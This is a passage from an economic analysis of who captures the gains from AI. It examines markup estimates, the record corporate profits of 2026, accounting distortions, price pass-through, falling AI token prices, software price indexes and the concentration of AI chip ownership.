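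The equation can also be used to check large markup estimates. With constant returns to scale, a markup of 1.61 means that 38% of revenue is profit, far more than companies report. If the markup were 1.61 and profit were 10% of revenue, returns to scale would have to be about 1.45, meaning that average cost is 45% above marginal cost. The industry studies that Fernald and colleagues cite mostly find returns to scale close to 1.

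### Have markups risen?

The study that did most to convince economists that market power has grown is De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020). Using the accounts of listed US companies, they found that the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. They treated the cost of goods sold as the flexible input, which covers materials, production wages and other direct costs. It excludes selling, general and administrative expenses, such as marketing, research, executives' salaries and other overhead.

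Fernald and colleagues show how much the choice of which costs to count matters, using the example of a company with $100 million of revenue, $70 million of direct costs and $20 million of overhead. With an elasticity of 1, the markup is 1.43 if only direct costs count and 1.11 if both do. If this company replaces $10 million of production work with AI software that costs $10 million, and books the software as overhead, its total costs stay the same but its markup on direct costs rises to 1.67. Firms could therefore raise this markup unintentionally by buying AI through the IT department.

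The estimates in this table come from the review, which compares several versions of each study.

| Study and data | Choice | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues, listed companies, 1980–2016 | Direct costs only | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| | Overhead added as a separate fixed input | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Traina, listed companies, 1950–2016 | Direct costs only | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| | Direct costs and overhead together | 1.15 | 1.17 |
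| Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle, US factories, 1977–2012 | One elasticity per broad industry | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| | One elasticity per narrow industry | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Narrow industry, elasticity varies with the mix of inputs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Demirer, US manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Technology raises all inputs' productivity equally | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| | Technology can make labor more effective | 1.25 | 1.30 |

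Traina co-wrote the review, so it isn't entirely neutral, but the pattern doesn't depend on that one study. Most of the rise in markups disappears when researchers let the elasticity vary more or count more of a firm's costs. In Demirer's estimates for Chile and Turkey, allowing for technology that favors labor turns a rise into a fall.

There is still a reasonable case that markups have really risen. De Loecker and colleagues find a steep rise even when they add overhead as an input, and also when they replace the estimated elasticity with the historical share of direct costs in total costs. They treat overhead as a fixed cost. Traina disputes this because overhead changes smoothly from year to year within a firm, as a routine expense would, whereas fixed costs usually change in jumps. Benkard and colleagues found that the original calculation drops the 27% of observations that lack an overhead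 figure, and that with the full sample the rise is smaller and concentrated in finance and insurance. De Loecker and Eeckhout have defended the omission, and Benkard's group has replied.

An older line of research compares the growth of output with the growth of all inputs, industry by industry, and usually finds markups of only 3 to 6%. A recent update also found modest markups for 1949 to 2016. This method doesn't require basing the estimate on a single input, but it usually assumes a constant markup, so it is better evidence of the level of markups than of their trend.

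The highest estimates of markups have implausible implications for the whole economy. Markups accumulate along a supply chain, because each firm adds its own to costs that already include its suppliers' markups. If purchased inputs are half of revenue, an average markup of 1.6 at each firm becomes a markup of about 4 on the economy's value added. According to Fernald and colleagues, a markup that high would imply strongly negative technological progress and a negative return on capital. Markups have therefore probably risen much less since 1980 than in the best-known estimates, though they may have risen somewhat.

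The markup fails as an early indicator of AI capture mainly because a rise cannot be attributed to a particular cause. It is also slow, since none of the estimates in the table goes beyond 2018. An increase would be worth taking seriously if it appeared in estimates based on labor and in those based on purchased inputs, within narrow industries, and with overhead included. Even then, the formula would not distinguish a markup that pays for an expensive invention from one that depends on keeping rivals out.

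### Record profits in 2026

Profit statistics don't require a model of production, and the main ones come out within two months of the quarter's end. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on November 25, reports that profits from current production rose $206.0 billion in the third quarter, after rising $384.0 billion in the second. These are changes in the annual rate, before corporate income tax.

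Tully (2026) reports in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average* that after-tax profits reached an annual rate of $4.42 trillion, or 13.37% of GDP. Profits had grown 23% in a year while GDP grew 6%, so their share of GDP a year earlier was about 11.5%. The share was mostly between 6% and 7% from 1945 to 2003, and averaged around 11% from 2010 to mid-2025.

Other writers report quite different numbers. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) gives 12.2% for the same quarter, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) gives 14.9% for the second quarter. That figure is probably profit before tax, since subtracting corporate income tax, about 2.8% of national income, leaves roughly 12.1%, close to Baker's 12.2%.

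The gap between Tully's and Baker's figures is about 1.2% of GDP, or nearly $390 billion a year, and most likely comes from two adjustments that the BEA makes for inflation and depreciation. If a refinery buys a barrel of crude oil for $60 and uses it when crude costs $80, its books show $20 of extra profit, though it has to spend that $20 to refill the tank. The BEA's inventory adjustment removes this gain. The other adjustment replaces the depreciation that companies claim on their tax returns with an estimate based on what the equipment would cost to replace at current prices. Both measures have risen sharply, but comparing Tully's figure for one year with Baker's for another can show a jump that didn't happen or hide one that did.

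Revisions are less of a problem for profits than for the labor share. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), the BEA first estimated that profits rose by $40.4 billion that quarter. By August, the BEA (2026) had raised the estimate to $74.4 billion, which nearly doubled the increase but changed the level of profits by less than 1%.

### Profits per unit of output

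Profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same year, these companies' productivity rose 5.0% and their labor costs per unit fell 0.8%, which implies that hourly pay rose about 4.2%.

Suppose a product sold for $100 a year earlier, made up of $58 of labor costs, $27 of other costs and $15 of profit. Labor costs have since fallen to $57.54 and profit has risen to $17.80. The 46 cents saved on labor accounts for about a sixth of the extra $2.80 of profit. Unless other costs fell, the rest came from a higher price.

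But pay rose, and without the productivity gain labor would have cost about $60.40. The gain was therefore worth almost $2.90, as much as the whole increase in profit. An economist could conclude from these figures either that firms raised prices faster than their costs or that owners kept the productivity gain. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how prices would have changed without the gain.

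The productivity figure is not independent of the profit figure, because the Bureau measures this sector's output by adding up the incomes that companies generate, including profits. An error that overstates profits therefore also overstates productivity. The sector's 5.0% productivity growth is about twice the 2.4% for nonfarm business as a whole, and a gap that large warrants caution.

### Separating AI from tariffs, inflation and tax

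Tariff refunds have distorted companies' reported profits more than the official profit figures. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had collected certain tariffs unlawfully, which obliged it to repay importers about $166 billion. The BEA recorded the whole sum in the first quarter as a capital transfer, a one-off payment unrelated to production, so it doesn't count in profits from current production. Companies, however, generally don't record an expected refund until they receive it, according to CLA's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, an accounting firm's guide. They had received about $100 billion by August, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Damage from the chaotic tariff regime cannot be refunded'*. The full refund equals 0.5% of annual GDP, and it can look like a surge in earnings in the quarters when companies receive it.

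Official profits rise if an importer keeps its price the same after a duty ends. A store that pays $100 for a lamp plus $10 of duty, and sells it for $130, earns $20. If the duty ends and the store still charges $130, it earns $30.

Inflation distorts profits in ways that the BEA's adjustments don't remove. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, when oil was expensive because of the Iran war, and almost two-thirds of the increase in profits over the middle half of the year came in that quarter. An oil producer whose wells cost the same to run earns more from every barrel, and that counts as profit from current production. Baker compares industries between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, when GDP grew 53.5% without adjusting for prices:

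| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals, mostly drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Retail | 110.6% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |

The largest increase has little to do with AI, and retail profits doubled too. Percentages exaggerate the growth of industries that earned little in 2019, and the table doesn't show how many dollars each industry added. The total comes out about a month before the industry figures, but it is the least useful for judging whether AI is responsible.

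A tax cut raises after-tax profits even if companies earn no more. The 2017 cut from 35% to 21% lets a company keep $79 of every $100 in profit instead of $65, an increase of more than a fifth. That can explain part of the difference between 2000 and now, but not the past year's jump. A smaller tax effect coincides with the AI boom. Tully dates the surge to mid-2025, and in July of that year Congress restored companies' right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. A company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion in tax at once instead of about $4 billion a year for five years, so its after-tax profit is $17 billion higher in the first year and lower in later years. But tax can't be the main cause, because unit profits, which the Bureau measures before tax, rose 18.7%.

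The rest is at least partly due to AI, but it is mostly the income of companies that supply AI equipment. Phillips (2026), in *A golden age of corporate profits*, quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI infrastructure companies would generate more than half of the S&P 500's growth in third-quarter earnings per share. The memory chip maker Micron and Nvidia would account for more than a third.

These profits can arrive before AI has made anybody more productive. Suppose a chip company sells $30 billion of chips that cost it $10 billion to make. It books the $20 billion profit immediately, while the buyer spreads its $30 billion cost over five years, at $6 billion a year. Together the two companies report $14 billion of extra profit in the first year, even if the chips have earned nothing. In each of the next four years, their profits are $6 billion lower unless AI brings in revenue. An investment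 boom therefore raises total profits while spending is growing and lowers them when it stops. Record profits in 2026 show that suppliers are collecting money from other companies, but they don't yet show that anyone is capturing a productivity gain.

Whether profits will stay this high is disputed. Tully expects them to fall as workers demand more and high margins attract competitors. *Record corporate profits* (Estrada, 2026) reports the opposing view of Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's Analytics, who thinks that weaker bargaining power for workers, dominant "superstar" companies, lower corporate taxes and cheaper debt have permanently raised the normal level. Since 2010, profits have averaged 11% of GDP for fifteen years without returning to 6 or 7%, which supports Zandi's view of the long-run level. This is only weak evidence about whether the extra two points gained since mid-2025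 will last.

### How companies' accounts change the figures

Investors mostly follow companies' reported earnings, which appear a few weeks after a quarter ends and show each company's profits. This is an advantage over the national accounts, but managers have more influence over reported earnings.

A company's reported profit depends partly on how long it assumes its servers will last. A company that pays $60 billion for servers records $20 billion of depreciation a year if it expects to use them for three years, and $10 billion if it expects six. If the servers bring in $25 billion a year after running costs, reported profit is $5 billion in the first case and $15 billion in the second, though the cash is the same. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its assumption for most servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its own for some servers from six years to five. If chips wear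 out or become obsolete sooner than expected, the company has to write off their remaining value, which lowers profit in a single quarter after several years of overstating it. The BEA uses its own depreciation rates, so this choice doesn't affect its measure of profits from current production.

Companies can also choose the country in which their profits appear. Suppose an American software firm produces $100 of value added a year, pays its staff $60 and keeps $40. It transfers its patents to an Irish subsidiary and pays it $30 a year to use them. The firm's American value added falls to $70, its domestic profit falls to $10, and its domestic labor share rises from 60% to 85.7%. The owners still have $40. If the firm later brings the patents home, domestic profit quadruples and the labor share drops back to 60%, which would look like owners suddenly capturing more of the gains. This distortion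 is so large in Ireland that its statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income alongside the standard ones.

The BEA's headline profit total includes what American companies earn abroad, so it doesn't change in this example. But dividing that total by GDP, as Tully does, compares worldwide profits with domestic output. If American companies sell more AI services in Europe through their European subsidiaries, the ratio rises even if nothing changes for American workers or buyers. Phillips also charts profits earned in the United States as a share of American corporations' value added, a better measure for this purpose.

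Transactions between AI companies also complicate profit data. Suppose a listed cloud company invests $10 billion in a private AI developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's computing. Supplying that computing costs the cloud company $4 billion. The cloud company reports a $6 billion profit because it records its investment as an asset rather than a cost, while the developer records a $10 billion cost. Together they have lost $4 billion, but an index of listed companies includes only the $6 billion gain, unless the cloud company's stake is large enough to require it to report part of the developer's loss. The national accounts cover both companies, but they count some of the developer's spending as investment in research, which reduces its measured loss.

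The same investment can produce a second gain if new investors later pay more for the developer's shares. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's stake in the AI developer Anthropic added more than $50 billion to its reported profit. Phillips writes that S&P 500 earnings rose about 50% from a year earlier, largely because of such gains at Amazon and Alphabet. Official profit statistics exclude these gains. By that measure, after-tax profits in the whole economy rose 18.2% over the same period.

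## Price pass-through: whether buyers receive the gain

A company's profit can rise while its customers gain even more. Whether customers gain more depends on price pass-through, the fraction of a change in cost that shows up in the price buyers pay. If the cost of making something falls by $2 and the seller lowers the price by $1, the pass-through rate is one half.

### What competition does to a cost saving

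Suppose a product costs $6 a unit to make and only one firm sells it. Demand follows a straight line that reaches zero at $14, and each dollar off the price brings in one more buyer. If the firm raises its price P slightly, it earns more from the 14 − P buyers who stay and loses its margin of P − 6 on those who leave. The two effects balance at $10, halfway between $6 and $14. When AI cuts the cost to $4, the halfway point moves to $9. With a for the price at which demand reaches zero and c for the cost,

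P = (a + c) / 2

so a monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on half of any saving.

Now let n equal firms sell the same product, each deciding how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. One more unit earns a firm the margin P − c, but it also pushes the price down by $1 on the q units the firm already sells, so each firm stops at q = P − c. Together they sell n(P − c) units, and buyers want a − P. Setting these equal gives

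P = (a + n × c) / (n + 1)

and a pass-through rate of n/(n + 1). As n grows, the rate approaches 100%, the result under perfect competition.

| Sellers | Price at a cost of $6 | Price at a cost of $4 | Pass-through rate | Buyers' part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $9.00 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | $8.67 | $7.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | $7.60 | $6.00 | 80% | 67% |
| 10 | $6.73 | $4.91 | 91% | 83% |
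| Perfect competition | $6.00 | $4.00 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns differ because the seller also profits from extra sales. The monopolist earned $16 on 4 units and now earns $25 on 5, so it gains $9. The four existing buyers save $1 each, and buyers gain another 50 cents from the extra sales. Buyers get $4.50 of the $13.50 total gain, even though the price fell by half the cost saving.

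All of this assumes every seller's cost falls at once. If only one of four sellers adopts AI, the price drops from $7.60 to $7.20, a fifth of that firm's saving, and its profit quadruples from $2.56 to $10.24. Once the other three catch up, the price falls to $6 and the early adopter's profit falls to $4. So ordinary competition produces a low pass-through rate while adoption is uneven. A low rate points to lasting capture only if it persists after most rivals have adopted AI.

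The general theory comes from Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*. When each extra unit costs the same to make and competition doesn't weaken or intensify as prices change, their formula reduces to

pass-through rate = 1 / (1 + θ × k)

Here θ measures how weak competition is. It is 1 for a monopolist, 1/n for n equal sellers and 0 under perfect competition. The value of k depends on the shape of the demand curve and is 1 when the curve is a straight line. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2% at every price, k is −0.5 and the monopolist's pass-through rate is 200%. The monopolist then charges twice its cost, so a fall in cost from $6 to $4 lowers the price from $12 to $8. A high pass-through rate therefore does not prove that a market is competitive, and this monopolist still keeps a third of the gain.

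Competition also does little for buyers when sellers can't expand output. Under perfect competition the pass-through rate is 1 / (1 + ε_D/ε_S), where ε_D and ε_S measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. If a 1% price rise cuts demand by 1% but raises supply by only 0.25%, buyers receive 20 cents of each dollar sellers save. Memory chips have been in roughly this position during the AI boom, and data centers probably have too.

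### How much innovators kept in the past

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates that American producers captured only a tiny fraction of the value of technological advances from 1948 to 2001, and that most of it went to consumers. The estimates cover the nonfarm business sector and its major industries. A 2004 version of the study put the fraction at about 2.2%. Innovators at first kept about 7% of the value, and that share fell by about 20% a year.

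For example, suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. Discounted at 9% a year, that is worth $1,111 today. The innovator's income from it starts at $7 a year and shrinks by a fifth every year, so it is worth about $24 today, or 2.2% of the total.

The estimate is an average, so a few companies could have kept far more. It counts only profits above a normal return on capital. It also covers years only through 2001, when after-tax profits were about half as large a share of GDP as they are now.

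AI suppliers may start with much more than 7%, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models and every user needs compute. Their advantage might also fade more slowly if customers build their operations around one supplier. If suppliers kept 30% at first and lost a tenth of that each year, the same arithmetic would give them about 14% of the total value, more than six times Nordhaus's figure. That would still leave 86% for everyone else, but firms that buy AI would receive it first, and they might not pass it on to their own customers.

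### The price of a fixed level of ability

How quickly an AI developer's advantage fades is visible in the price of matching an older model. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, recorded how the cheapest price for a given benchmark score fell as new models came out. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the steps were:

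| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Five companies made these models, and within 21 months the price fell by a factor of more than 300. Buyers who needed only GPT-4's ability benefited greatly, and OpenAI kept its lead at that level for less than a year.

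Epoch AI describes this as a 40-fold price drop per year, based on a line fitted through the points. The first and last prices alone give about 27-fold per year. Almost all of the drop came before June 2024, and the price barely moved in the next seven months. Across six benchmarks and several levels of ability, the annual drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and may not last. The data stop in early 2025, so they miss almost two years of price changes since.

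Other measurements are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by about 5 to 10 times a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of getting one correct answer fell by 24.5 times a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2 times a year on a harder set. Prices are clearly falling, but the speed varies too much between tests to calculate a pass-through rate to the nearest 10%.

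Cheaper hardware explains only a little of the decline. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy about twice as much performance after 21 months. Smaller models, better software and thinner margins account for the rest of the 300-fold fall, but the price series can't show how much each contributed.

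Firms don't necessarily pay less for AI as a result. *The Price of Progress* also found that running the most capable models has become more expensive. Newer models often work through a problem at length before answering, so if the price per token halves but an answer takes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs five times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that harder tasks will keep these costs high, since developers can't spread them over more users as they can with training costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost is real in the short run but that the price of any given ability soon drops.

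Both can be right, because they describe different buyers. A firm that is content with last year's ability benefits from the falling price, but a firm that must match its rivals' latest model pays the frontier price every year. For the second firm, the useful number is its AI bill as a fraction of what AI saves. If AI does $50 of work for a $2 fee, the supplier gets 4% of the gain. If the fee rises to $30, the supplier gets 60%, even if the price per token falls. *The Price of Progress* and Epoch AI measure prices but not savings, so this fraction can't be calculated from their data alone.

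### Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's losses

Profits along the AI supply chain are very uneven. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had $115.8 billion of revenue and $65.3 billion of net income in one quarter, or 56 cents of after-tax profit on each dollar of revenue. If Nvidia had earned 20 cents on the dollar with the same costs and taxes, its customers would have paid about $63 billion for the same chips instead of $115.8 billion. Some of the net income may be gains on stakes in other companies rather than chip earnings, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

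Nvidia's customers have still gained, since a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year. Sellers can pass on a large part of a technical advance while earning a very high margin, though the margin shows that they could have passed on more.

Memory chips look worse for buyers. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, reports that the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and uses Korean export prices as a guide to AI's input costs. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26.0% in the year to April 2026, the fastest rise in data going back to 1984. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure, because the producer price index covers goods made in the United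 States and the most advanced AI chips mostly come from Taiwan.

Buyers who never use AI also pay for the memory shortage. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, checked the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that prices had risen about 70% since November 2025. They attribute most of that to data centers' demand for the same type of memory. The higher prices transfer money from ordinary buyers to chip makers, whether or not AI raises productivity.

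AI model developers are in the opposite position. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received, not counting costs excluded from the adjusted figure. Its customers and free users received more than they paid for, and its investors covered the difference.

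OpenAI's spending includes research and the training of future models, so its loss does not prove that it sells below the cost of answering queries.

Prices below cost would be weak evidence that buyers will keep the gain. Suppose a developer loses $10 billion a year for three years to attract customers, then earns an extra $15 billion a year in profit for five years because those customers can't easily leave. At a discount rate of 10%, the losses cost its investors about $25 billion in today's money, and the later profits are worth about $43 billion. Buyers receive $30 billion and then pay back $75 billion, so an economist who looked only at the first three years would find them getting the whole gain.

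The plan fails if customers can switch. The table of GPT-4-level prices shows how quickly rivals caught up in 2023 and 2024, and any developer that had raised its price for that level of ability would have lost its customers. This is less certain once firms have connected a supplier's AI agents to their files, permissions and daily procedures. Price increases at renewal, or discounts that customers get only by committing for several years, would be a better early signal than losses, because they would suggest that a developer is starting to capture the gain.

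### From firms that use AI to their customers

The most direct official evidence on the second step is *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a BEA working paper covering 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023. It compares the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest, before and after the start of 2022. The ranking comes from a companion paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), which uses Census Bureau surveys of firms' AI use.

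Output prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than expected from the earlier pattern. Highfill and Samuels also estimate how much each input's price added to the price of output. Rearranging their estimates, as in the identity Lieberman and colleagues applied to airlines, shows who received the productivity difference between AI-intensive and other industries. Productivity here means output relative to all inputs, not only hours. The figures are percentages of output per year, relative to the other industries.

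| Recipient | Gain |
|---|---|
| Buyers, through slower price growth | +2.28 |
| Owners, through the return on capital | +0.98 |
| Workers, through pay | −1.13 |
| Suppliers of energy, materials and services | −0.01 |
| Total, equal to the productivity difference | +2.12 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that buyers received more than the whole gain and owners also gained, partly at workers' expense. The estimate for owners is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Labor's share of output also fell about 1.1 percentage points a year faster in AI-intensive industries.

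The timing makes an AI explanation doubtful. Annual price growth in the AI-intensive industries rose from 1.2% before 2022 to 2.3% afterward, while elsewhere it rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. Inflation was high in 2022 and 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the industries that use AI most spend far less on materials and energy. Pay explains more of the difference than materials do. In other industries, pay's contribution to price growth more than doubled, mostly because of workers without college degrees, while in the AI-intensive industries it fell slightly. The workers' minus 1.13 therefore comes largely from strong demand for labor elsewhere.

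The AI-intensive group has only 22 observations after 2021 (11 industries over two years), and the study weights small and large industries equally. Highfill and Samuels got similar results when they ranked industries by AI use in 2018. They treat this as support, but it also suggests that the method picks up something lasting about these industries, since generative AI was not in use in 2018. They make no causal claim. The data end in 2023, more than two years before the paper appeared in April 2026.

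Monthly price indexes show changes much sooner. Producer prices for application software rose 8.5% in the year to May 2026, the most since at least 1998, according to O'Trakoun. Consumer prices for software and accessories rose 14.5%, the most since the series began in 1977. Software firms are among the heaviest users of AI, so these increases look like the opposite of pass-through.

Higher costs could explain part of the rise. David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, argued in April that most companies had probably not yet saved much with the newest models, and were even less likely to have passed savings on to consumers. Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026) reports that Kelly expected AI spending to raise inflation in the short term, through electricity, construction and memory chips. If a software firm's computing bill rises by more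 than AI saves it in programmers' time, a price increase passes on a higher cost. Distinguishing this from capture requires data on the firm's costs, and markup estimates are not a substitute because automation distorts them.

### Quality changes in the price of software

Much of the recorded increase in software prices may also be an error. The software index rose about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73%, after falling roughly 5% a year for 25 years. Barbarino and colleagues looked for reasons for the increase.

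One was that the BEA category for consumer software, which contains no storage devices, used a Bureau of Labor Statistics index that includes flash drives and blank discs. The chip shortage therefore showed up as software inflation, and by their estimate this mismatch accounts for about a quarter of the rise.

Changes in quality were harder to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the price of the same product from month to month. When software came in numbered versions, the old version got cheaper as the new one arrived, and the discount roughly measured the improvement. Subscriptions update continuously, so there is no old version to discount. A spreadsheet program that gains an AI assistant and costs 10% more is recorded as 10% more expensive, with no adjustment for the assistant.

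Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of AI models on a range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% in those four months. They then asked how the index would have changed if some of that improvement had reached consumer software.

| Treatment of the index | Annualized price change |
|---|---|
| As published | 73.1% |
| Storage devices removed | 52.0% |
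| Also, a quarter of the AI improvement counts as better software | 22.0% |
| Also, half of the AI improvement counts as better software | 1.1% |

The same price data are consistent with very fast inflation or almost none, depending on an assumption nobody can check about how much AI improves the software. A model that scores 39% higher on coding and legal tests does not make a family's budgeting program 39% more useful, and someone who ignores the assistant gets nothing for the higher price. The paper treats the benchmark gains as an upper limit on the improvement in consumer software. Removing storage devices is the only adjustment in the table that corrects a known error.

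The BEA planned to replace the index in its annual update on September 30, 2026. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes the replacement as a mix of the old index and producer prices for game publishing and for web hosting. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reports that analysts expected this change, together with changes for legal and investment services, to lower core inflation by about 0.2 points. Axios considered the changes technically sound but noted that they came less than a year after President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A price index can serve as a warning about AI only if the public trusts that nobody manipulated it.

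Overstated prices also make output and productivity look lower than they are, because statistical agencies calculate the quantity of output by dividing revenue by a price index. The labor share, which uses current dollars, doesn't change. A gain that reached buyers as better software would then be missing from the data on productivity, prices and pay.

### Usage limits, free services and secret discounts

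Subscriptions can distort a price index even when quality stays the same. Suppose an AI service costs $20 a month and a typical customer makes 200 requests, or 10 cents each. A year later the service costs $30 and the customer makes 600 requests, at 5 cents each. The index rises 50% although the price per request has halved. Barbarino and colleagues suspect that some recent increases are like this, with firms charging more because people use the AI features more. The index can also miss a price increase. If the company keeps the price at $20 but cuts the monthly limit from 200 requests to 100, heavy users pay twice as much per request and the index doesn't change.

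Price and output statistics mostly miss the gains from free services. If someone cancels a $15-a-month translation app because a free chatbot does the job, consumer spending, a component of GDP, falls by $15 a month. The customer has the same translations and an extra $15 a month, but the price index for translation apps doesn't change. Statistics that leave out this gain overstate how much of the benefit companies capture. The gain may not last, though, because a company that gives a service away may later charge for it or fill it with advertising.

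The prices businesses pay are the least visible. Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a token price series because most pricing is private and posted prices may not match what large customers pay under contract. Suppose a developer lists a price of $10 and charges its largest customers $6. If it cuts the list price to $8 and leaves the contracts alone, an index of posted prices falls 20% although those customers save nothing. The index would fall just as much if the developer also raised the contract price to $7. A developer that expected a rule based on posted prices could easily satisfy it this way.

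Highfill and Samuels conclude that statisticians need a new measure of each industry's AI spending and a new price index for that spending that holds quality constant. The spending data would be easier to collect because firms know what they paid after discounts. It would also show how much of an industry's revenue goes to AI suppliers, even without agreement on a fair price for a token.

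## Compute ownership, and who owns the owners

Pay, prices and profits reflect money that has already changed hands. Ownership of compute can give an earlier signal, because companies buy chips before the chips earn anything. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in the first half of 2025 that about three months passed between buying its chips and earning revenue from them. Chips then bring in money for several years, so the companies that own them now are roughly the ones that can collect the income from compute over the next three to five years.

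The list can't show whether that income will arrive. A list of fiber owners in 2000 would have included WorldCom and Global Crossing, which soon failed.

The sums are much larger now. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns AI chips puts 2025 capital spending at about $110 billion for Microsoft, about $90 billion for Alphabet and $72 billion for Meta.

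If all $740 billion bought equipment that lasts five years, the four companies would need about $195 billion a year from it, after running costs, to earn a 10% return. OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of computing, has revenue of only about $10 billion a quarter. The companies actually need less than $195 billion, because some of the money buys buildings that last for decades, including Amazon's warehouses. Google and Meta can also earn part of the return through better-targeted advertising. But the $195 billion covers only one year's spending, and the next year's spending will require additional income.

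### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. A million of Google's newest TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, count as 2.3 million H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The shares in this table are based on the implied total of about 20 million.

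| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | almost 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| Chinese companies together | about 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | more than 3 | about 17% |

The top five companies owned 71% of AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Governments and universities own little of the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies also own most of the large AI supercomputers.

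Nvidia makes most of these chips but does not publish a list of its customers, so Epoch AI has to estimate who owns them. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from the company's revenue. Nvidia has said that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data center sales, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI checks the result against each company's capital spending and adds 3 to 6% to the big buyers' chip counts, since they probably pay 5 to 10% less per chip. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result and a range. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

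Estimated ranges for two companies' compute can overlap even when it is certain which company has more. Suppose Nvidia sold between 10 and 16 million H100-equivalents, of which one company bought 20% and another 15%. The first has 2.0 to 3.2 million and the second 1.5 to 2.4 million. The ranges overlap, but the first company always has a third more than the second.

The method is weakest for the most recent quarters, which are the ones an early warning depends on. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and Epoch AI carried them forward with small adjustments. For 2025 it gave Amazon and Google the same 9% of Nvidia's data center sales because it had little evidence to separate them. Epoch AI has also published different figures for the top five's share. Its newsletter gave about two-thirds, up from about 60%, while its data page gives 71%, up from 63%. The share rose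 by 7 or 8 points in both, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

That trend may not have continued into 2026. The top five own only about 60% of Nvidia's chips, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves account for the rest of the group's lead. Nvidia said its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026 came mainly from other customers.

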